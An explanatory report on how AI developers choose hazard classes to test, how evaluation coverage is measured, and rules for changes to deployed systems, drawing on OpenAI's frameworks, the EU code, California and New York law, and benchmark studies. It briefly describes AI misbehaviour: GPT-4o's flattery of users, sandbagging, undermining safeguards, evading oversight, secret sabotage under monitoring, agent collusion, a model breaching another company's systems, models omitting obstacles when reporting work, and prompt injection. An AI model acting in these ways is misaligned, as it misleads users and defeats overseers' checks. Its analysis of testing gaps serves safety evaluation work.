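# Scope of safety evaluations and rules limiting unreviewed changes to deployed AI systems

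## Hazards, evaluations and changes to a deployed system

Companies that release artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them beforehand for certain kinds of harm, such as help with building weapons, but not for others. After release, they retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, connect new tools and adjust filters. Such changes can worsen a harm that no test tracks. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made the ChatGPT assistant flatter its users, and the company had no release test for this fault. Safety evaluation and change control are both relevant to this problem. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines safety evaluation as the assessment of a model's or system's capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential impacts. Change control is the set of rules that determines which alterations to a working system need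 review before they are made.

### From training to release

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, adjusting the weights until the network has learned general patterns. Post-training then adapts this base model for a purpose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, and the training process scores them against a set of reward signals and adjusts the weights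 to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each signal counts shapes the model's final behaviour.

The deployed system is everything that shapes what users receive. Besides the model's weights, it includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator to the model), filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, tools, retrieval (looking up documents for the model to read) and routing (choosing which model handles a request). For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and other applications.

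The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once the weights are frozen, evaluators examine a fixed version of the system, and users then talk to that same version without changing its weights. A fixed, identifiable version is called a snapshot. A product name is less specific, since it may refer to one snapshot in March and another in June.

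On this account, an evaluation holds only until the next update, and updates are frequent. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the model's first year. For each update, staff test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it. Some researchers are working towards models whose weights would keep changing during use, which would leave evaluators with no fixed model to test. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that the leading models did not yet do this at scale.

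### Hazard classes, evaluations and coverage

Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies this definition to advanced AI but notes that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should identify. A hazard class is a kind of harm that one can name and assess as a single item, such as help with cyberattacks or encouragement of self-harm.

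How finely a developer divides hazards into classes affects whether gaps in its testing are visible. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that the company's first safeguards for people in distress prioritised acute self-harm. It also describes a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might fail to recognise the danger and could subtly reinforce the belief. A developer with a single entry for "mental health" could mark it as covered after testing only suicide prompts. Separate entries for mania and self-harm would show that mania had not been tested.

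An evaluation is a planned test or study of an AI system that provides evidence about one or more hazard classes. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, because testers with little access or time often miss faults.

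A blocking evaluation, whatever its method, is one whose bad result stops a release until the developer has dealt with the problem. In the process OpenAI described in May 2025, the blocking evaluations mostly covered direct harms by a malicious user. The company also tested for hallucination (fluent false statements) and deception, but used those results more to track overall progress than to block a launch. In the same document, it committed to start treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking. It also tested candidate models with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are much better evidence of what people like than of what harms them.

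An unevaluated hazard is a hazard class for which no evaluation informs the decision to release or change the system. A test does not count as such an evaluation if a research team runs it but the release team never consults the results.

Coverage is the share of relevant hazard classes that have a valid evaluation. One can count the classes equally or weight them by severity, and the two figures can differ widely. For example, if eight of ten relevant classes have valid evaluations, coverage by count is 80%. If the other two carry half of the total severity weight, weighted coverage is 50%.

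Calculating the share of hazards that a safety evaluation covers requires knowing the total, which is in doubt for AI. In older engineering fields, engineers complete a full list of hazards before operation begins. The safety analysis, a written record of which accidents or harms the analysts considered and why they accepted the risk, is based on that list. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls such a list infeasible for AI because new capabilities and risks become apparent only when testing resembles deployment.

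### Three ways evidence can be missing

Safety evaluations may not cover hazards that nobody has thought of. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk each can reveal and placed only two under entirely unforeseen behaviours. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a procedure for controlling the probability of meeting a new type of failure after release. The developer repeatedly runs the system on independent inputs drawn from the expected pattern of use and checks each failure against those already seen. But the method needs a function that recognises failures. If the reviewers do not regard flattery as harmful, the procedure will not count flattering answers as failures, however many inputs the developer draws.

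In other cases, people know of a hazard but no release test covers it. In May 2025, OpenAI was researching users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work was not yet part of its process for approving releases. After the company's announcement in October 2025, heise online reported in *ChatGPT* that emotional dependence, psychosis and mania would be added to the models' safety tests.

A hazard can also lack evidence when a test for it exists but the test conditions do not match use. OpenAI found that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. A test made of single questions would capture only the first response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a similar result for models that researchers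 had fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The definition of coverage includes the word "valid" because of cases like these, so a test that does not resemble use should count as a gap.

These three problems need different remedies. A hazard that nobody has thought of needs open-ended search, and *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring that search separately, by how quickly it finds harm categories that are not in any catalogue. A known but untested hazard needs a decision to build the test and act on its result. A test run under the wrong conditions needs to be redesigned, and it helps if the publisher states which languages, jurisdictions and settings the test leaves out, as the same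 paper recommends. Outsiders often cannot distinguish the first problem from the second. For example, OpenAI's account of the sleepless driver does not show whether anyone had thought of the case beforehand.

### The three layers at which a system changes

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, divide changes after release into those to the model, to the surrounding system and to the surface.

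A model-layer change alters the model's weights through further training, distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) or quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits). For example, a hosting company might move a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to save memory. The model's name and instructions stay the same, but some answers may differ.

The system layer holds the system prompt, filters, retrieval, tools and routing, and changes to it can have abrupt effects. On 14 May 2025, somebody altered the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that a user who asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary received a long reply about "white genocide" in South Africa. That July, a code update restored a set of discarded instructions and was live for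 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI traced both episodes to instructions and code around the model and mentioned no retraining. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a deployment may also acquire new tools after its initial evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that developers should evaluate an update in the exact configuration they will deploy, including its memory, tool policies and workflows.

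The surface is the point of access. Members of the public mostly use an app, while other companies' software calls the model through an application programming interface (API). If a developer adds a filter to its app but not to the API, a researcher who tests through the API examines a different system from the one app users receive. Filters can also differ between sellers of the same model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not.

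Some of these changes are much easier to undo than others. An operator who finds that retrieval supplies a harmful document can delete it. If further training has put a harmful pattern into the weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that there is no reliable way to remove only that pattern. The practical remedy is usually to return to an earlier snapshot. But a change that is easy to undo can still have wide effects while it is live, as the Grok episodes showed.

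### Gates and what they can detect

A gate is a rule that a change may not take effect until it has passed a stated review. Often a re-evaluation trigger, a stated condition under which a change requires new evaluations, starts the review. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes software. The safety claim applies to one model version, one scaffold (the software around the model) and one set of permissions. If any of these changes, the developer reruns the evaluations, and in the meantime the agent may propose code but may not merge it into the product.

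In that example the developer reviews its own change. Such a gate is quick, and its reviewers know the system, but it depends on the company following its own process. In May 2025, a change to Grok's prompt skipped xAI's code review for such changes, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Under prior approval, a regulator reviews the change instead. This makes the decision independent of the company, but it causes delay and requires the regulator to acquire expertise. A pre-authorised change plan reduces the delay. The regulator approves a description of future changes and their tests in advance, and changes within the plan need no new approval.

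Outside review of AI systems before release remains limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The World Internet Conference reviewed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements under an indicator that includes control over deployment.

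The result of a review depends on what it examines, whoever conducts it. Suppose a company runs a homework assistant for teenagers. Its review consists of three evaluations, and the company blocks a change unless harmful answers stay below 1% on each. The company trains an update to make the assistant more encouraging.

| Hazard class | Evaluation in the gate | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
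|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Yes | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Instructions for self-harm | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Help with making drugs | Yes | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Encouragement of extreme dieting | No | 1% | 9% |

The company has figures for only the first three rows, and it releases the update. A second update could have the same three test results but leave dieting advice at 1%. The gate would pass both, because it uses only the first three rows, so a pass does not help distinguish the harmful update from the harmless one. It would help to some extent if encouragement of dieting tended to rise and fall with instructions for self-harm, but someone would first have to establish that link.

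A general check for altered behaviour does not close the gap by itself. *RADE* (2026) suggests running the same requests through consecutive versions of a system and measuring how often the type of outcome changes:

$$D = \frac{\text{number of requests whose type of outcome changed}}{\text{number of requests in the set}}$$

The type of outcome is what the system does with a request, such as answering it, abstaining or passing it to a human. Suppose the company's set happens to include twenty questions about dieting, which the old version answers with sensible advice and the new one with praise for fasting. Both outcomes are "answer", so $D$ is zero on those questions. *RADE* acknowledges this limit and recommends scoring the content as well, which requires someone to decide first what counts as a bad answer about dieting.

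The company could adopt a stricter rule and hold back every change that might affect a hazard it has not evaluated. That would have stopped the encouraging update, but also a patch to curb the dieting advice, since the patch affects the same untested hazard. Nuclear regulators have long had a rule for changes that fall outside a plant's safety analysis, but the list of possible accidents at a power plant is far more settled than the list of possible harms from a chatbot. The rule for changes that may affect something outside the tested hazard classes should therefore be considered together with how complete the list of those classes is.

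## How the list of hazards to be evaluated is drawn up

A developer cannot test for every harm someone might suggest, so it has to choose which ones to test for. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they choose and what they do with the test results. The European Union and some US states have also defined harms in law or official codes.

### OpenAI's five criteria

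OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) draws candidate hazards from the company's own research and, where OpenAI thinks it appropriate, from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies, the US government and legal requirements. If staff judge that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI may list it as a Tracked Category or a Research Category. The company measures Tracked Categories at every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards for them. For Research Categories, it is still working out how the harm would happen and how to test for it.

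A capability can become a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria below. The examples in the last column are inferred from the wording of the criteria and are not OpenAI's own.

| Criterion | What must be true | What it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm | Harms whose mechanism nobody has worked out |
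| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Harms that appear only after months of use |
| Severe | The harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A chatbot's part in one user's death |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Scams that AI makes no larger or cheaper |
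| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Slow harms that people can still correct |

The tracked list has three capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, staff write a threat model, which describes who could do what with the capability and how much damage would follow. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews and approves each threat model. The threat model supplies two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

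Staff choose the evaluations only after these steps, so a hazard dropped earlier is never tested under this framework. OpenAI has other safety work for less severe harms, including rules on what its models should refuse. The biological tests follow the five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release.

Under the measurability criterion, a hazard can be dropped from the list of things to be tested partly because it is hard to test. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked list to the research list. It still considered a nuclear attack severe enough to matter, but explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that would-be builders also face physical barriers such as access to fissile material.

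No Research Category has a High or Critical threshold of its own. This is reasonable in one respect, because a company cannot follow a rule that depends on a threshold it cannot measure, and it may be more honest to label the hazard as unfinished research. The research list also has some practical effect. It includes sandbagging, which means underperforming in tests compared with real use, and the ability to undermine safeguards. If a model reaches High in a tracked category and also proves able to undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to justify releasing it despite that ability.

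### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It rated persuasion risk as Critical if a model's content could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The April 2025 version dropped the category and did not move it to the research list.

OpenAI gave two reasons for excluding persuasion from its framework. It believes that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and mentions its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-made content. It also concluded that persuasion risks do not meet the framework's criteria, given how the framework defines severe harm. The company said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as banning political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. It would also keep studying how its models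 affect users' emotional well-being.

OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Severity is the most likely one, because an influence campaign can swing an election without killing anyone. The harm also tends to build over weeks, which makes persuasion a poorer fit for the fifth criterion, although an election result is hard to reverse. Measurability is a weaker reason to exclude persuasion, since OpenAI had already rated earlier models on it.

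Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's new framework divided safety experts. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas and warned that the framework's own list of changes was incomplete.

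The old Critical level for persuasion supports the critics. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests could talk a laboratory worker into handing over a pathogen, or an engineer into switching off a safeguard, and the result could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Parts of this danger remain on the research list, where long-range autonomy includes social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) and undermining safeguards includes deception. But the framework no longer requires OpenAI to measure persuasion itself, and neither list includes the weaker kind, which shifts opinions without causing mass casualties.

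The severity criterion would also exclude the flattery in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released that same month, because agreeing with one user's delusion is very unlikely to kill thousands of people. OpenAI could therefore have followed this framework without testing for flattery.

Google DeepMind decided differently about manipulation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum capability the model would need to play a part. On this basis, the company added a threshold in September 2025 for harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, and kept cyber operations as a capability to investigate. All three companies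 were looking for severe harm, but their lists differed. The choice depends heavily on which routes to harm staff find credible and what they think they can measure.

### The rewrite OpenAI announced

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of the company Hugging Face.

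OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it applied the existing framework. The 2025 text had said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes a framework, still in preparation, for the documentation that should exist before a frontier training run continues. That work concerns how to argue that a training run is safe, and it does not add hazard classes to the tracked list.

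OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its public report on the model's safety tests, was published on 17 November and still uses the three categories from April 2025. As quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated both versions of the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and rated the Astra version High for self-improvement. It also reported that both versions were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI therefore tests for some things outside the three tracked categories, but it has published no threshold for them, so outsiders cannot tell how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

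### Definitions of catastrophic risk in US law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, sets a lower bar than OpenAI. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it.

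New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It listed weapons, as well as crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention, but had no separate item for evading control. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

The words "single incident" matter more than the numbers. An AI system that contributes to one accident killing 200 people would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's, which starts at thousands. Suppose instead that a chatbot contributes to 60 suicides over a year, each in a separate conversation. The total exceeds California's threshold of 50, but there was no single incident, and encouraging self-harm does not fit easily under any of the kinds of conduct that California names, so a developer could comply with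 the definition without ever looking for this pattern.

### The EU's fixed list and open search

The European Union combines a fixed list of hazards with a duty to look for others. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. The chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

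Before a company places such a model on the market, it has to identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. Commitment 2 covers the identification step, and Appendix 1 gives the details. Four risks must always go through the process, even if they fail the company's own inclusion test: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

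The company must also search for other risks, starting with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Staff list candidates within these types, using outside research, what they know about the model and similar models, and information from the authorities. Appendix 1 gives examples such as major accidents and harm to public mental health. Staff then decide which candidates count as systemic, based on features such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

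The European Commission's code covers a risk only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. The code is less strict about slow harms than OpenAI, which requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. Under the code, irreversibility is only one of several features that strengthen the case for including a risk. OpenAI also leaves a hazard off its tracked list if the hazard cannot be measured, whereas companies that sign the code recognise the importance of precaution where data are too weak for a complete assessment.

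OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company intends to meet both the California law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, 13 months after the company stopped tracking persuasion.

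OpenAI sets levels of risk for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release often suits these risks better than testing before release. This is plausible for organised campaigns, because a thousand linked accounts posting the same persuasive paragraph are easier to recognise than the paragraph alone, which looks much like ordinary writing. Monitoring is less suited to a model that manipulates its own users through flattery, because there is no hostile account to find. It also produces evidence only after people have been exposed. If OpenAI relies on monitoring alone, a model will be released without being evaluated for manipulation, even though manipulation is on OpenAI's list of hazards.

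### How well the frameworks identify risks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four areas, including risk identification. For this area, the reviewers looked at how a company classifies known risks, whether it commits to an open-ended search for unknown ones, and whether it models the steps by which a risk turns into harm.

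The median score for risk identification was 16%. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best score achieved by any company on each criterion would score 47%. Across all four areas, the median was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to search for previously unknown risks, one of the weakest areas assessed. Stelling and colleagues observed that the frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and do not set out a process for detecting new threats.

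The reviewers based these figures on written commitments, so a company that searches widely for hazards without promising to do so gets little credit, while one that makes a promise and neglects it may score well. They recorded whether a commitment was present but did not judge its quality. Scoring also involved subjective judgement, though the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion so that others could check it.

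The scoring criteria follow a risk management framework by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the scoring study, so a low score partly measures distance from the method this group recommends. Even so, the near-zero result on unknown risks does not depend much on fine judgements about weighting, because most companies had promised almost nothing to score. The result is good evidence of what companies have committed to do, but much weaker evidence of what their staff do. It also does not measure how many harms have tests.

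### Closed lists compared with open duties

A closed list is easier to enforce. If a company has named cybersecurity, an inspector can ask for the cybersecurity results and compare them with the threshold. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to take their promises seriously, but probably also to promise less. A company can avoid the risk of breaking a promise to test for emotional dependence by never making one. The statutory definition sets a minimum, but it leaves out most harms that accumulate one user at a time.

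An open duty to identify risks covers more, but it is harder to check. To prove a breach, a regulator would need to show that a company should have found a hazard it left out. That is easiest to show when the company's staff already knew about the hazard. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have argued that nobody had thought of emotional reliance, since its own researchers were studying it. If a hazard appears in no internal document, the regulator would have to know more about the model's likely effects than its developer did.

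Few regulators have the staff to watch the frontier of AI development and work out what it means for enforcement. When the European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the experts who had led the drafting warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had this job. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

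Without that capacity, an open duty may add little to the fixed list. OpenAI's governance framework describes a broad process for identifying risks, with contributions from academics, industry bodies and governments. The resulting categories are cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four that the EU already requires. OpenAI may have considered others and had good reasons to reject them, and its reports on individual models could go further, but the framework does not list any rejected candidates.

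A regulator could more easily check whether a company had met its duty to identify hazards by examining the search as well as the resulting list. It could ask who took part, how long they spent, which hazards they considered and why they left some out. This would not prove that the list was complete, but it would let outsiders challenge particular decisions. Outsiders could challenge OpenAI's removal of persuasion because the company had tracked it publicly and then had to explain why it stopped. When a company rejects a hazard before it reaches any published list, outsiders usually see neither the decision nor the reason.

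## How coverage is measured and what the measurements show

A coverage matrix compares a developer's evaluations with the hazards they should detect. Each row is a hazard class, each column is an evaluation, and each cell gives the number of that evaluation's questions that bear on that class. If a row contains only zeros, none of the developer's evaluations test for that hazard class.

### The matrix and three measures

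The matrix below describes an invented chatbot. Its weights add up to 100 and reflect one reviewer's view of how much damage each class could do.

| Hazard class | Weight | Science exam | Hacking tasks | Bias test | Fact quiz | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading human control | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help with biological weapons | 25 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 20 | 30 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
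| Discrimination | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3,800 | 0 | 3,800 |
| False statements | 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 6,000 |

Three measures summarise such a matrix. Each class $i$ has $q_i$ questions, a weight $w_i$ and a test validity $v_i$, which ranges from 0 (no usable test) to 1 (the tests closely match real use).

$$\text{Question share of class } i = \frac{q_i}{\sum_j q_j}$$

$$\text{Class coverage} = \frac{\text{number of classes with a valid test}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

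$$\text{Weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Four of the five classes have a test, so class coverage is 80%. Evading human control has no test and carries 40% of the weight, so weighted coverage is 60%. The reviewer might count the biological weapons test at half its value, because it is a science exam on textbook facts about pathogens and an attacker would mostly need practical help in a laboratory. Weighted coverage would then fall to 47.5%. The developer could truthfully announce 10,000 safety questions, but 98% of them concern discrimination or false statements, which together carry 15% of the weight.

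Class coverage is easy to inflate. If the developer splits false statements into ten topics and tests each one, 13 of 14 classes have a test and class coverage rises to 93%. Weighted coverage stays at 60% if the ten topics share the original five points. But weighted coverage depends on the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer who gave evading human control a weight of 10 instead of 40 would calculate 86% from the same tests, so the figure means little unless the weights are public.

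All three measures also depend on the list of rows. If the reviewer adds an untested class with a weight of 50, weighted coverage drops from 60% to 40%, even though the chatbot and its tests have not changed.

### Questions counted against the EU code

In *Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues counted how many benchmark questions address the 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (ways it tends to behave) in the EU's code of practice. They read the public documents of five large developers to see which benchmarks the companies use, picked five of those benchmarks, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions.

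A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every question with the capabilities and propensities it tests. The researchers compared its labels with those of human experts on 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then decided which items contribute to each of the code's four main risks, because the code does not specify this.

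| Risk | Questions assigned to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on weapons knowledge |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight |

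No question tested for self-replication, automated AI research or evasion of human oversight. Two propensities also went untested: colluding with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them.

The 88% for manipulation means very little, because more than 100,000 of those questions count as tests of hallucination, and most of them come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions. A wrong answer about chemistry shows that a model lacks knowledge, not that it can talk a user into something. Loss of control has a similar problem. Of its 844 questions, 813 concern misalignment with human intent, and Prandi and colleagues found that most of these are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

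Class coverage can be a generous measure. In the study, 17 of the 22 capabilities and propensities (77%) have at least one question. If a class needs 100 questions to count, coverage drops to 12 of 22 (55%). Autonomy, which has five questions, counts under the first threshold but not the second.

The choice of benchmarks weakens the study. The researchers wanted the tests that companies most often cite in public, which are mainly exams of knowledge and reasoning. Their survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic both use tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the six benchmarks do not include them, so the 17 weapons questions understate even what companies publicly report. Small counts are also unreliable, because the experts disagreed with more than a fifth of the model's capability labels. The zeros are more reliable as a description of these six benchmarks, since a labeller that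 finds about three-quarters of the relevant questions would probably have found some if any existed.

Public tests for three of the five empty classes exist elsewhere. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists RepliBench, which has 86 tasks on self-replication; SHADE-Arena, which covers secretly sabotaging a task under monitoring; and ColludeBench, which covers hidden collusion between agents. By September 2026, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had sorted 19 public benchmarks under the code's four risks and used them to score 18 models (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, 2026). The models' scores dropped by 14 to 37 points when the researchers used worst-case results instead of averages. A row with many questions can therefore still mislead if a good average hides one bad result.

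### Known risks and missing severity

Of the 210 safety benchmarks in the January 2026 review by Yu and colleagues, 170 (81%) use prepared prompts, such as templates that swap one ethnic group for another, to check for familiar problems. Another 33 look for new forms of risks that researchers already expect. Five test for faults that machine learning specialists had documented but safety testers had mostly ignored, such as poor performance on inputs unlike the training data. The remaining two test for unforeseen behaviour.

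The review also shows why weighted coverage is hard to calculate from published tests. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those justify the distinction with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. Validity is also doubtful, because 143 benchmarks test a single exchange, while people often have much longer conversations with chatbots.

One remedy the review proposes is to multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse by how often real users raise the subject:

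$$\text{Calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of the test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of queries and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of queries gives about 1 failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content. Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from their inputs. These results measure only frequency. A reviewer would still have to multiply by severity, because one failure on self-harm may do far more damage than hundreds on sexual content.

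Prevalence also depends on where people use a model. In a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each gave responses below the "Good" standard in 12.5% of cases involving a suicide attempt. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for gpt-5.6-sol, largely because the researchers assumed that many more teenagers use ChatGPT. That estimate multiplies several rough assumptions, and the automatic grader agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled answers. Still, the example shows that the estimated harm from a hazard can change when a product gains users, even if the model stays the same.

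The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and call their counts indicative. The number of benchmarks also does not show how many hazards they cover, since 170 benchmarks could all test the same ten harms. Few target unforeseen behaviour, which is unsurprising because people usually build a benchmark around a harm they can already describe. They are more likely to discover new harms through red-teaming or studies of users.

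### Agent benchmarks that disagree

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as sending emails or running code. In May 2026, Li and colleagues published a matrix showing which of ten risks each of 40 agent safety benchmarks covers. It separates the risks that a benchmark mainly targets from those it only touches on. Nine of the ten risks are the main target of at least three benchmarks. Multi-agent risks have the most, with nine.

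No benchmark has robustness as its main target, though seven touch on it. This category includes an agent acting on a hallucination, one error causing others later in a plan, and an agent behaving safely under one wording of a request but unsafely under another.

A class coverage of 90% is weak evidence of depth here. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and give the agents a limited set of tools. The six memory benchmarks all test attacks from outside, and none tests what happens when an agent summarises a long history to save space and drops an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure safety without measuring usefulness, so an agent that refuses everything could get an excellent score on them.

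Li and colleagues then ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the safety rankings agreed. Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all rankings match and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.10. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, but the safest on AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email.

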